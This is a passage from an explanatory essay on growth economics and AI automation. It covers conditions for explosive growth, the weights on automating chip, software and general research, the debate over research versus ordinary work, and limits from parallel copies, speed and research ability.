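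Without any such input, any positive return to research would make growth explosive. If natural resources have a 5% share, r only has to be above 0.05. The table leaves out the modern economy with human researchers because it has no loop of this kind. Families have not responded to higher output by raising more researchers.

### Four routes to an explosion

Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, but economists took a long time to model it. In 2019, Aghion, Jones and Jones worked through four cases in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* and sorted the results into two types. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date, as in hyperbolic growth. They point out that writers who predict a "singularity" in a particular year often mean different things by the word. The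 computer scientist Vernor Vinge appears to have meant Type II, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who chose 2045, appears to have meant Type I.

Automating the production of goods leads to Type I if technology keeps improving at a steady rate, because each improvement lets the machines multiply faster.

Automating the production of ideas can lead to a Type II growth explosion even while people make all the goods. The result that general research alone falls short assumes a higher β. Aghion and colleagues get the explosion only if past discoveries make new ones easier to find, which means a β below 1 in Jones's equation (with λ at 1). American data suggest a β of about 3. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that evidence of ideas becoming harder to find points to values at which growth would slow.

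AI might not need the long training that slows human researchers. But as Aghion and colleagues point out, if researchers have already made the easier discoveries, AI would face the same shortage of good ideas.

Their third case shows that machines need not do everything. Here the elasticity of substitution between tasks, θ, is 1, and machines do some of the tasks in both production and research. Trammell and Korinek give the condition for Type II growth as

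ξ/(1 − α) > β

where ξ is the percentage by which the rate of discovery rises when the number of machines in research rises by 1%. With λ at 1, ξ is simply the share of research tasks that machines do, just as α is the share of production tasks that they do. If both shares are one half and β is also one half, the left side is 1 and growth explodes. With β at 3.1, machines doing all the research would also have to do more than 68% of production, compared with a capital share of about 40% today.

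The published proof of this third case contained a mistake, but correcting it did not change the condition. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, reports that Trammell found the mistake and supplied a correct, nontrivial proof. Jones had long suspected a neater proof existed, and in December 2025 he got one from the AI model ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

In the fourth case, an AI improves its own intelligence until it is far beyond any person's. Aghion and colleagues divide work into cognitive and physical tasks and ask how unlimited cognitive ability would affect output. Using that ability directly in production might raise output fairly little, because almost everything people buy also requires physical work. To raise output substantially, a superintelligent AI would have to find ways to make physical work more productive too, and it could do so without limit only if the laws of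 nature allowed it.

### Who would pay for faster research?

The loop assumes that the economy keeps spending a fixed share of its output on research, but companies might cut that share if research became too fast. A firm pays to invent a better product because it expects to profit until a rival overtakes it, and faster invention shortens that period.

Aghion and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which machines do the first step of each invention and people do the second. As machines speed up the first step, the next invention arrives sooner, and firms have less reason to pay people for the second. If machines finished their step instantly, the reward for human research would fall to zero and growth would taper off.

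According to Trammell and Korinek, many older growth models already treat capital as the only input to research, usually to keep the algebra simple. These models predict no explosion in growth, even with research fully automated, because investment stops being worthwhile once inventions replace each other too quickly. This limit comes from how firms recover their costs, so governments could loosen it by paying for research themselves. The limit would also matter less to a company that expected to make the next invention too.

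### Davidson's 2021 report

In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson used growth theory to check whether there was any strong reason to dismiss a forecast by his colleague Ajeya Cotra. Cotra had put the chance of "transformative" AI, which would raise world growth to 20–30% a year, at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100.

In the most thorough survey of economists one researcher could find, the respondents expected output per head to grow by an average of 2.1% a year until 2100. All of them thought there was at least a 90% chance that average growth would stay below 5%. But they rated their own expertise at only 6 out of 10, and the organisers had shown them growth figures only for the twentieth century. The questions didn't cover advanced AI, or outcomes the respondents thought had less than a 10% chance.

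Davidson argued against relying on such forecasts mainly because AI could restore the historical loop between ideas and population by replacing people in both production and research. He also argued that models built to explain recent steady growth, which do not depend on guesses about ancient populations, usually predict explosive growth too if machines can replace workers easily enough.

His third argument does not rely on a model. Annual growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% and a few hundred more to reach 3%, so 120 years of steady growth are not enough to rule out another increase.

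Davidson found some of the objections partly convincing, including the point that no single part of the economy has grown explosively so far. He concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation was also highly plausible.

### Partial automation across the economy

The 2021 report treated research as a single activity. Five years later, Davidson and colleagues (Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek) divided it into software research, hardware research and general research, and let AI do only part of each. In their model, growth is explosive if

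fY + fS · rS + fH · rH + fA · rA/(1 − α) > 1

Each f is the share of tasks AI has taken over in production (Y), software research (S), hardware research (H) and general research (A). Each r measures the returns to research in that field.

If a 1% increase in the number of AI workers leads the economy to add further AI workers totaling more than 1%, each increase leads to a larger one.

In production, 1% more workers at every task would raise output by 0.6%, because labour's share is 0.6. The extra equipment that follows multiplies this gain by 1.67, to 1%, and the economy can then buy 1% more AI workers. If AI does only a share fY of the tasks, the gain is fY%, so the weight on production is 1.

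In software research, the extra workers find ways to run AI with less computing, so the same chips support more AI workers. In hardware research, they design better chips, so the same money buys more computing. Both raise the number of AI workers without the rest of the economy having to grow first, so neither return needs dividing by 1 − α.

In general research, the extra workers improve technology throughout the economy. This raises output, then equipment, then spending on AI workers, as in the loop at the start of this section. The weight is again 0.32/0.6, or 0.53.

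| Kind of work | How it leads to more AI workers | Weight | Contribution if AI does 13.3% of the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Higher output pays for them | 1 | 0.13 |
| Software research | Each needs less computing | about 1 | 0.13 |
| Hardware research | Computing costs less | 5 | 0.66 |
| General research | Better methods raise output, which pays for them | 0.53 | 0.07 |

The weights add up to about 7.5, so AI would need to take over only about 13% (1/7.5) of the tasks in each field for growth to become explosive. Even past that threshold, growth might not take off at once. If the weighted sum of the automated shares is only slightly above 1, each round of investment and discovery adds barely more than the last, and the rounds can take decades.

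The condition also assumes that inputs substitute for one another fairly freely. When θ is 1, a shortage of people in the remaining tasks slows growth but never caps output. When θ is below 1, that shortage can cap output even if AI does well over 13% of the work, although Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still explode if automation spreads quickly enough.

### How much rests on computer chips

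Hardware research contributes about two thirds of the total in the 13% example, but its weight of 5 is also open to question. That weight is the r implied by Bloom and colleagues' figures for transistor density, assuming all progress in chips came from chip research. Trammell and Korinek accept it only if the industry did not benefit from discoveries elsewhere. If chipmakers relied on advances in optics and chemistry that others had paid for, automating chip research alone would achieve less than the record implies.

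The 13% threshold is sensitive to this number. When Bloom and colleagues measured progress by productivity in semiconductor manufacturing, r was a little above 3, which would raise the threshold to about 18%. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers by Davidson and colleagues in World Commerce Review, gives hardware ten times the weight of final goods, which would lower the threshold to 8%. Without any hardware automation, AI would have to do about 40% of the tasks in each of the other three fields.

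The weight on software is uncertain too. Trammell and Korinek cite a 2025 review by Daniel Eth and Davidson, which found that the computing needed for a given AI capability had roughly halved each year. The number of AI researchers had grown a little more slowly than this efficiency, implying an r somewhat above 1. As with chips, this estimate attributes to researchers progress that may have depended on other things, such as more computing power for experiments.

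The low weight on general research is uncertain, because r would only have to rise from 0.32 to 0.6 for the loop to sustain itself. Trammell and Korinek report that Ekerdt and Wu put r at about 0.6 after allowing for the falling average ability of researchers. If official statistics had captured only half of technological progress, r would be about 0.65 and the strength of the loop about 1.1, just past the threshold.

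On the usual estimate, though, AI that did all general research and nothing else would bring the total only to 0.53. AI could supply the remaining 0.47 by taking over 47% of the ordinary work that people do now, or by doing a much smaller part of the research on chips. The case for an explosion from research alone therefore depends mainly on chips and software. A cure for cancer or a better battery would add little to the feedback loop, however useful it was.

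## Does research's small share of wages show that it matters little?

American employers spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour in formal research. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, argues from this that anyone who wants to create the most economic value should use AI to automate ordinary work, because that is what the economy pays most for.

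They accept that AI used only for research would raise growth, but they deny that research would be the best use of such AI, either before or after it overtakes people at every task.

### Erdil and Barnett's case

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics splits growth in output per hour worked into contributions from extra equipment, a more skilled workforce and TFP. TFP accounts for 0.8 percentage points of the 1.9% annual growth from 1988 to 2022.

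Erdil and Barnett then ask how much of the 0.8 points came from research. For research that private firms paid for, they use the Bureau's figure of 0.2 points. Government pays for only about a quarter of American research, but its research may benefit other people more. Here they use an estimate by Fieldhouse and Mertens, in *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023), that government research accounted for about a quarter of TFP growth, or another 0.2 points. All research therefore accounts for 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or roughly 20%. Fieldhouse and Mertens lowered their estimate to a fifth in a December 2025 revision, which barely changes the total.

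Investment follows a similar pattern. Extra equipment accounts for about 50% of productivity growth and private research for about 10%. If returns diminish equally fast in both, we would expect firms to invest five times as much in equipment as in research. They do, spending about $5 trillion a year on capital and $1 trillion on research.

The last part of the case concerns elasticities, the percentage by which output rises when an input rises by 1%. Erdil and Barnett put labour's elasticity at 0.6 and guess that research's is about a fifth of that, or 0.12. Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply about 0.3 for research, but only if research causes all TFP growth, an assumption Erdil and Barnett call unsupported. Even at 0.3, research would have half the effect of labour.

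They also anticipate the objection that these figures understate research's contribution, because its benefits spread to other firms and researchers duplicate each other's work. They find that plausible but doubt that these effects could make research responsible for most TFP growth. They argue that productivity differs so much between countries and decades that many other things must affect it too.

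### What the 0.2 points leave out

A company that develops a drug earns money by selling it. If a rival uses what the company learned to develop a better drug, the company's research has also produced a benefit it was never paid for. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calls the first gain a direct return and the second a spillover. The 0.2 points cover only spillovers, but the bureau points out that the total effect of research includes both.

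The accounts count the direct returns to research separately, as part of capital's contribution, because a firm's past research is an asset it owns. FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, puts research's part of that contribution to labour productivity growth at 0.3 percentage points in both 2023 and 2024, and the average from 2020 to 2024 was about 0.26 points. Adding this average to the 0.4 would raise research's share of productivity growth from a fifth to about a third. However, those five years are a poor guide to the previous thirty, because the contribution swung between zero and 0.6 points around the pandemic.

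Leaving out direct returns also makes the comparison with investment misleading. Firms decide how much to spend on research based on what they expect to earn from it themselves, so there is no reason to expect their spending to match the size of the spillovers.

The 0.2 points also rest partly on an assumption. In describing its method, the Bureau of Labor Statistics says it assumes a 30% rate of return on private research and 10% on public research. If the true return on private research were 60%, the same spending would account for 0.4 points. The figure is a reasonable estimate, but it can't show that the return to research is low, because the Bureau had to assume a return to calculate it.

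Better technology also leads firms to buy more equipment. A bakery with an improved recipe sells more bread and buys another oven. Growth accountants count the oven as capital, although the bakery would not have bought it without the recipe. Dividing the 0.4 points by the labour share of 0.6 includes the contribution of this extra equipment and gives 0.67 points, or 35% of productivity growth.

| What counts as the contribution of research | Percentage points of growth a year | Share of the 1.9% |
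|---|---|---|
| Spillovers from private research | 0.2 | 11% |
| Private spillovers and government research | 0.4 | 21% |
| Both, plus the investment that follows | 0.67 | 35% |
| All TFP growth, plus the investment that follows | 1.33 | 70% |

The table leaves out direct returns. Firms' own research is a form of capital that grows as technology improves, so adding both corrections in full would count some of it twice.

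The last row is closer to idea production in the broad sense, since it also covers better management, learning by doing and the spread of existing knowledge. Better management and learning by doing largely consist of finding better methods, but they happen on the job. AI doing ordinary work might therefore produce those ideas too, so this part of the 70% supports the case for automating ordinary jobs as much as the case for automating research.

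A surgical technique can raise productivity for years as it spreads from one hospital to another, but someone has to discover it first, and the gains stop once every hospital uses it. The spread of knowledge can therefore account for a large share of average growth over 34 years, even if growth could not continue for long without new discoveries.

### What another dollar of research brings

A competitive employer hires people until the last one adds only as much to revenue as they are paid. Wages therefore measure what one more worker is worth to the employer. A bus driver's wage is close to the driver's value to society, but a researcher's may be far below it, since rivals, customers and later researchers get much of the benefit.

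In *Measuring the Social Return to R&D* (1998), Jones and Williams used a growth model to show that earlier estimates of the return on research, which came from comparing firms and industries, are a lower bound on the return to society. They concluded that, even on conservative figures, the best level of research spending would be at least two to four times the actual level.

That is a large correction, but it doesn't reverse Erdil and Barnett's ranking. If research spending should be four times its present level, labour in general would still cost five times as much as research labour, rather than 20 times. Erdil and Barnett's two elasticities, 0.6 and 0.12, also differ by a factor of five. Jones and Williams's factor of four is a minimum, so the true gap could be smaller.

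Fieldhouse and Mertens examined every major change since World War II in federal research funding at the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. They picked out the changes that were mostly unexpected and had no obvious link to economic conditions, and followed productivity for 15 years after each. They chose these changes because Congress may spend more on research because the economy is doing well, so simply comparing funding with productivity would be misleading.

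Extra civilian research that increased the government's stock of research by 1% eventually raised business TFP by about 0.2%, but the effect became statistically clear only after 8 to 15 years. Some of the gain came indirectly, because states and cities also built more schools, universities and roads. After allowing for this, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that 1% more civilian government research raises output by about 0.06%.

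Research's elasticity of 0.06 is only a tenth of labour's, yet its return is very high because the stock of research is so small, averaging 3.9% of national output. Adding 1% to that stock therefore costs 0.039% of output. That one-off spending raises output by 0.06% a year, or about $1.50 a year for every dollar spent. The full estimates in *The Returns to Government R&D* range from 140% to 210% a year, down from 150% to 300% in the 2023 version. By contrast, a dollar spent on ordinary labour in a competitive market produces about a dollar of output, once.

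This evidence is a limited guide to AI. Most of the extra civilian money went to NASA and the National Institutes of Health, and a relatively large share went to basic research, which companies do little of. The estimates also cover only modest budget increases, and the return would fall if research grew tenfold.

Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers proposed a simpler calculation in 2020. Suppose a country did no research for a year. It would save that year's research budget, but lose the growth the research would have brought. American output is about $30 trillion a year, and Erdil and Barnett's figures imply total research spending of about $1.3 trillion. If research adds 0.4% to output each year, skipping a year would lower output by $120 billion in every later year. At a discount rate of 5%, that loss is worth $2.4 trillion today, so each dollar of research returns about $1.80. If research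 causes all TFP growth, each dollar returns about $3.60.

Jones and Summers used a narrower measure of research spending and found it hard to get the return below $4, even on very conservative assumptions. In the semi-endogenous model the return would be lower, because later researchers would make some of the missed discoveries. With research effort growing by 4% a year, the $1.80 would fall to about $1.00 and the $3.60 to about $2.00. Neither version includes longer lives or benefits to other countries.

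Most of these estimates suggest that society spends too little on research, but they don't show that companies would use AI to correct this. Erdil and Barnett argue that spillovers support their view, since a company has less reason to use AI for research if it can't profit from most of the benefits. They expect AI companies to earn more from systems that can use a browser and ordinary office software than from systems with the reasoning ability of a Nobel laureate. High social returns to research don't refute this forecast, because it concerns what companies will pay for. Governments could change what gets funded by paying for the research themselves.

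### Counting by task or by dollar

The growth condition from Davidson and colleagues gives general research a weight of 0.53 and production a weight of 1. By this measure, automating 1% of the tasks in general research would strengthen the loop about half as much as automating 1% of the tasks in production.

But 1% of production is much more work than 1% of research. If total wages for ordinary labour are 20 times those for research, automating 1% of production replaces 20 times as much in wages. Per dollar of wages replaced, general research then has a weight of 0.53 × 20, or about 10.6, against 1 for production. This calculation combines Davidson and colleagues' condition with Erdil and Barnett's wage ratio, and neither source makes the comparison.

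Erdil and Barnett's own figures lead to a similar conclusion. They think labour has five times the effect of research on output but costs 20 times as much. An extra dollar's worth of work in research would therefore raise output about four times as much as an extra dollar's worth elsewhere.

The factor of ten is rough. The wage ratio covers all formal research, including work on chips and software, while the 0.53 covers only general research. The wage ratio also leaves out spending on laboratories, which Bloom and colleagues counted as part of research effort. Labour's share of a $30 trillion economy is about $18 trillion, or 14 times the $1.3 trillion spent on research of every kind. Using 14 instead of 20 would lower the factor from ten to about seven.

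An imaginary economy with 200 ordinary workers and 10 researchers, all on the same pay, shows when each measure is the right one. AI workers arrive, each as good as a person, and either all take ordinary jobs or all go into research. The table shows how many times larger output eventually becomes than it would have been without them, once equipment and laboratories have caught up. It leaves out any further AI workers that the extra output could buy.

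| AI workers added | All in ordinary jobs | All in research, elasticity 0.32 | All in research, elasticity 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05 times | 1.45 times | 1.15 times |
| 200 | 2 times | 5.1 times | 1.8 times |
| 2,000 | 11 times | 17 times | 2.9 times |
| 20,000 | 101 times | 58 times | 4.6 times |

The first ten AI workers do far more good in research than in ordinary work, because they double the number of researchers but add only 5% to the ordinary workforce. As more arrive, new ideas get harder to find and research's advantage shrinks. With an elasticity of 0.32, ordinary work overtakes research at about 5,800 AI workers, nearly 30 times the original workforce. With Erdil and Barnett's 0.12, this happens at about 150 AI workers, which is still fewer than the number of people.

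Research is therefore the better use of AI workers while they are scarce, and ordinary work becomes the better use once they are very plentiful. They would probably be scarce at first. Ten million of them, for example, would roughly double the number of researchers in the world but add only about 0.3% to its 3.6 billion workers. Even if each were several times as productive as the average worker, ordinary output would rise by around 1%.

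The gains from research would take longer. If research effort doubled and firms adopted every discovery immediately, Jones's equation implies that output would be about 17% higher after ten years and eventually 45% higher. Even the ten-year gain is larger than the 5% from ordinary jobs. But Fieldhouse and Mertens detected a clear effect from civilian research only after a lag of 8 to 15 years, so a company or government that wanted results within five years might reasonably choose ordinary work.

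### Weapons, medicines and the limits of output as a measure

Output doesn't fully measure how much a technology changes the world. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion, less than 1% of what the United States produced in 1945 alone. The bombs added almost nothing to output, yet they changed how powerful states deal with each other.

Military research fits this pattern. Fieldhouse and Mertens found little evidence that extra defence research raised productivity within 15 years. They suggest that secrecy limits the spillovers, that much of the money goes on product development, or that the benefits take longer to appear. Yet defence research in the same decades produced missiles and submarines that mattered greatly to the balance of power. A government with a limited supply of AI might use it first for weapons, code-breaking or chip design, even if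 automating shops and offices would make the country richer.

Medicine raises a similar problem. A drug that prevents an early death may be cheap to make, and the added years of life count toward output only through what the person goes on to produce. Someone with a fatal disease would probably value a cure far above its effect on national income. New kinds of AI could also have important effects that output doesn't measure. If research produced minds much more capable than any today, who makes important decisions might change more than output does.

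Besides their argument about output, Erdil and Barnett claim that AI will speed up medical and technological progress mainly by doing ordinary work, because experiments need buildings, instruments and supplies. The history of smallpox offers some support. Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796, but the disease disappeared only in the late 1970s, after health workers had run vaccination campaigns across the world. Eradication required nearly two centuries of ordinary work as well as Jenner's discovery.

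Matching humans at ordinary jobs could also transform society without any new inventions. Most adults depend on wages, and a government that no longer needed its citizens' work might treat them differently. A country with machines that could do every factory job could also build existing weapons in huge numbers. Erdil and Barnett expect waves of automation to displace many workers and change public opinion about AI before growth becomes explosive or life expectancy rises sharply. The distinction between value and transformation therefore weakens the argument from wages, but it doesn't by itself show that automating research matters more.

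### Could AI do all research and few ordinary jobs?

Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI could take over research while leaving most other work to people. They reviewed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that six needed only abstract reasoning. Just one of those six, standardising drug doses and the methods for making medicines, was among the five most important tasks. They then had the AI model GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations into those that need only abstract reasoning, those that also need complex use of a computer, and those that need someone to be physically present. The model classed much of the work as needing more than abstract reasoning.

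They conclude that to do a researcher's whole job, AI would have to use software, coordinate with colleagues, keep a long project on course and handle laboratory equipment. AI with those abilities could also do much of the work in other industries, so they expect it to take over routine jobs first.

The evidence for this is fairly thin. It comes from two researchers and an AI model, who in early 2025 judged tasks from one-line descriptions. The descriptions are ranked by importance, which is a poor guide to how much time each task takes. Of the eight tasks that failed the test for medical scientists, only three clearly describe manual work: handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and using laboratory instruments. Others, such as planning studies, mostly require judgement over a long period, and AI could acquire that well before it could run a laboratory. Mathematicians and software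 researchers hardly need laboratories.

Some features of research could also make it easier to automate than its difficulty suggests. A research group can test 100 ideas from an AI system and discard 99, whereas a hospital can't accept a surgeon who succeeds in only one of 100 operations. Researchers are expensive, so replacing them could be worthwhile even when AI still costs too much to replace cashiers. In fields such as software, few rules require a person to do the work.

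Still, the claim is hard to dismiss for research as a whole, which includes growing cells, running trials and repairing instruments. If the claim is right, AI that could do all of this could usually do other jobs too. If AI did all the research while people did every other job, the reason would then mainly be choice, regulation, or a shortage of chips and robots. By contrast, AI could end up doing ordinary jobs but not research simply because research is harder.

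If AI took over ordinary work first, that would cause the first large rise in growth, as Erdil and Barnett predict. Automating research afterwards would have a much larger effect than automating it today, because once machines also did the ordinary work, explosive growth would require returns to research of perhaps 0.05 rather than 0.6.

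## Do better and faster researchers count for more than extra ones?

A laboratory with spare computing power could run more copies of an AI researcher, run each copy faster, or run a more capable system. Jones's equation represents all three with a single number, R, raised to the power λ. Ten times as many researchers would therefore have the same effect in the equation as the same researchers thinking ten times as fast.

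But λ accounts for people duplicating each other's work when they work in parallel, and thinking faster doesn't by itself cause duplication. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, interviewers asked five AI researchers in March 2024 to imagine a company with 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. That is 900 times as much labour. With λ at 0.5, putting all 900 into R makes discoveries 30 times as frequent. Applying λ only to the number of copies makes them 164 times as frequent, if nothing has to wait for experiments.

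### Ten copies or ten times the speed

Suppose that N researchers at normal speed add N^λ · A^(1−β) to technology in a year. If they all work s times as fast, they get through s years of work in one calendar year, so

dA/dt = s · N^λ · A^(1−β)

Speed multiplies the whole expression, whereas λ shrinks the effect of extra copies.

| λ | Discoveries with ten times the copies | Discoveries with ten times the speed | Copies needed to match ten times the speed |
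|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 10 times | 10 times as many |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 10 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.3 | 2 times | 10 times | about 2,150 times |

The speed column assumes that researchers never have to wait. If fixed-pace experiments take up half of a project's time, thinking ten times as fast finishes the project only 1.8 times as quickly, and infinitely fast thinking would only double the pace. But a fast researcher can work on other projects while waiting, just as extra copies would. With λ at 0.5 and enough equipment, ten times the speed should therefore produce between 3.2 and ten times the discoveries.

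This gives AI laboratories an option that human ones lack. If the computing power each copy needed rose only in proportion to its speed, a laboratory could replace 1,000 copies with 100 that ran ten times as fast. If λ were 0.5 and the copies never had to wait, the laboratory would make discoveries 3.2 times as quickly on the same chips. In practice, chips run AI less efficiently at high speed. There is also a limit to how fast they can run a single copy, beyond which extra chips can only add copies.

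With λ at 0.5, Bloom and colleagues' data imply a β of about 1.8. A lasting tenfold rise in copies would eventually make technology 1.9 times as advanced, while a lasting tenfold rise in speed would make it 3.6 times as advanced. If a richer economy spent its extra output only on copies, the feedback loop through general research would have a strength of 0.47. If it could raise speed in the same proportion instead, the strength would be 0.93, still just short of the level at which growth explodes. It probably couldn't keep raising speed that way for long, because buying more chips mostly adds copies, and faster thinking requires better chips or software.

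### How much research can run side by side?

Nobody knows λ with any precision, and forecasters mostly choose a value by judgement. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) uses a λ of about 0.5 for coding. Its model succeeds the one behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, allow for a penalty that gets worse with size. Their figures amount to a λ of 0.7 as a company grows from 800 to 4,000 staff, and 0.3 from 4,000 to 200,000.

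If λ is constant, even at a low value, each doubling of researchers brings the same percentage gain, however many there already are. Trammell (2026) finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A second copy of the same research paper is worth almost nothing, so extra researchers help only if they can work on different useful tasks and combine the results.

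Trammell therefore adds a second input, which he calls parallelization technology, meaning the ways of dividing research, coordinating it and combining the results. Software that lets many AI agents work as a team is an example. Effective research effort then depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology. If a laboratory can divide its work among at most 10,000 researchers, another 90,000 add nothing until someone finds a better way to organise them.

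The effect on an AI feedback loop depends on how quickly the limit rises. If it keeps up with the supply of AI researchers, the usual predictions hold. If it rises more slowly than that supply but faster than technology, growth still becomes explosive, but later. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. Trammell thinks that the limit has rarely mattered, because researchers themselves were scarcer, and that economists have barely studied it.

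λ could be lower for identical copies than for people, because copies tend to have the same ideas and blind spots. Trammell suggests Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. He says copies of today's AI systems differ from each other much less than people do. But he expects developers will eventually be able to make them more varied than a human team, because artificial networks are easier to alter than brains.

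Other differences favour AI. Copies don't need the years of training that people do, and they can share code and experimental records. Part of the apparent penalty for people working in parallel also arises because a growing field hires less able researchers or bids up salaries, so spending rises faster than the work done. Neither would happen in the same way with copies. Trammell expects a large one-off gain from easier coordination, but points out that it would not remove the limit.

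Some evidence suggests that AI is drawing human scientists towards the same questions. *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl, 2026) cites an analysis by Hao and colleagues of 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as others and received 4.8 times as many citations, but they studied a 4.6% narrower range of topics, and their work led to 22% less follow-on engagement between researchers. The narrowing is small beside the rise in papers, and more productive scientists may simply have been quicker to adopt AI. The study also concerns people using AI tools, so it is weak evidence about λ for a laboratory staffed by AI.

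Trammell proposes a more direct test. Experimenters could give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and compare their progress over a fixed period. This would show at what size extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, and how far better coordination tools raise that size. The fixed period matters because over a longer one, the problem would get harder as agents used up the easy improvements, and experimenters could mistake the slower progress for duplicated work.

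### How many copies is a better researcher worth?

Ability is harder to put into an equation than numbers or speed. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, convert it into an equivalent number of researchers:

effective researchers = K · C^γ

K is the computing power used to run AI researchers, C is the capability of the system, and γ is how much capability counts relative to running more copies. C equals e raised to the system's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one number. Each additional point therefore multiplies C by e, or about 2.72, and the number of effective researchers by e^γ.

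Cunningham and colleagues report estimates that imply a γ of 0.15 to 0.3. A system that scores one point higher is then as useful as having 16% to 35% more copies of the old one, since e^0.15 is 1.16 and e^0.3 is 1.35. The uncertainty grows quickly over larger differences. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. For the same amount of K, the formula gives 11 times as many effective researchers with the newer model if γ is 0.15, and about 120 times as many if γ is 0.3.

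The data behind γ are weak. The value comes from a 2023 study of the trade-off between training a better model and running a weaker one for longer, which can often produce the same result. To express it in points on the index, Cunningham and colleagues had to take the ratio of estimates from two studies, which used different tasks and different generations of models. They call the estimate out of date and say the science of how capability contributes to research is at a very early stage.

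Total research effort rises by less than the number of effective AI researchers, because it also includes people and computing power for experiments. In the same model, the gain is multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. If that share were 20%, one more point on the index would raise research effort by only 3% to 6%. Companies have published almost no data on this share.

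The formula implies that enough copies of a weaker system can always replace a better one. That is reasonable for checking a million lines of code, but less so for understanding a proof that none of the copies can follow. Several slower runners can't replace a sprinter, to use an example from Epoch AI's essay on the economics of star AI researchers. If employers could make up for lower quality with greater numbers, they would hire more people at lower pay, so large pay gaps suggest that they can't.

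Pay is only indirect evidence of how much researchers differ in ability. A large gap in pay can reflect a small gap in ability, just as a sprinter who is 1% faster than everyone else may win every prize. Pay can also understate the differences between researchers, because they keep little of what their discoveries are worth to other people.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* quantifies "research taste", AI researchers' term for skill at choosing experiments. The model assumes that the best one in a thousand researchers has 3.7 times the taste of the median one, and that taste follows a lognormal distribution, in which equal steps above the median multiply taste by equal amounts. The average researcher then has about 1.09 times the median taste, so filling a laboratory with copies of the one-in-a-thousand researcher would raise average taste 3.4-fold. If discoveries rose in proportion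 to taste, achieving the same gain by adding staff would take nearly twelve times as many people with λ at 0.5.

The 3.7 figure is an assumption and covers only the range of human ability. On the same curve, a researcher three times as far above the median would be about 50 times as good as the median researcher at choosing experiments. No person is that far above the median, so we can't check whether the curve still holds there.

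### What would a slower laboratory lose?

A laboratory with vastly better staff than today's is hard to imagine, so Greenblatt and Lifland consider worse staff instead, which is somewhat easier. They compare three imaginary AI companies, each with the same total computing power, equal to 10 million of Nvidia's H100 chips running for a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
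| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Ability | Nobody above today's median | As at a leading AI company | Everyone near today's best |

Greenblatt compares three hypothetical companies. NormalCorp resembles a company today, SlowCorp's staff work 50 times slower, and AutomatedCorp has 200,000 AI researchers who each work 50 times as fast as a person. He guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of the time or less. He argues from this that AutomatedCorp should make progress about ten times as fast as NormalCorp, or faster. His best guess is 20 times as fast.

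With λ at 0.3, the equation with separate terms for copies and speed implies that 50 times as many researchers, each working 50 times as fast, would make progress about 160 times as fast, even if they were no better at research. Anyone who guesses 20 is therefore assuming that limited computing power for experiments holds back most of the gain.

The argument assumes that adding research labour helps about as much as removing it hurts, and Greenblatt and Lifland discuss several reasons why this might not be true. People get less done in a one-week project than in an average week of a year-long one, because they need time to get started. SlowCorp also loses its few best researchers, who may matter most, while AutomatedCorp mainly replaces average researchers with good ones. And companies may already have balanced their spending on staff and chips, so losing labour could hurt much more than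 adding it would help. Similarly, a farmer with a hundredth of the usual water grows far less wheat, but a hundred times as much water on the same land hardly helps.

Greenblatt's reply to the farming example is that the computing power used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012. Research kept advancing throughout, so today's balance of staff and chips is nothing special. He also imagines aliens who really are as slow as SlowCorp's staff. They could make the same argument about moving up to our level, and unless we know that returns start to diminish at exactly our speed, we should expect a similar gain from the next step.

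The reply is only partly convincing, since AI researchers changed their methods as chips became plentiful. Slow aliens would presumably have developed methods that needed little labour, so they would lose less from being slow than a modern company would if its staff suddenly slowed down. The guess that SlowCorp makes a tenth of the progress may therefore overstate how much labour matters. No data support the comparison, and Greenblatt accepts that a confident answer would require experiments that vary the amount of labour.

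### Amodei's marginal returns to intelligence

The marginal return to an input is the extra output that a little more of it brings. An air force with no spare planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposes applying this idea to intelligence by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon.

He lists five things that can limit what intelligence achieves. Cells and animals grow at their own pace. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where researchers have too few accelerator results to choose between their many theories. Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict, laws and habits slow down change, and nothing can break the laws of physics. Intelligence can loosen some of these limits over time. For example, biologists might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals.

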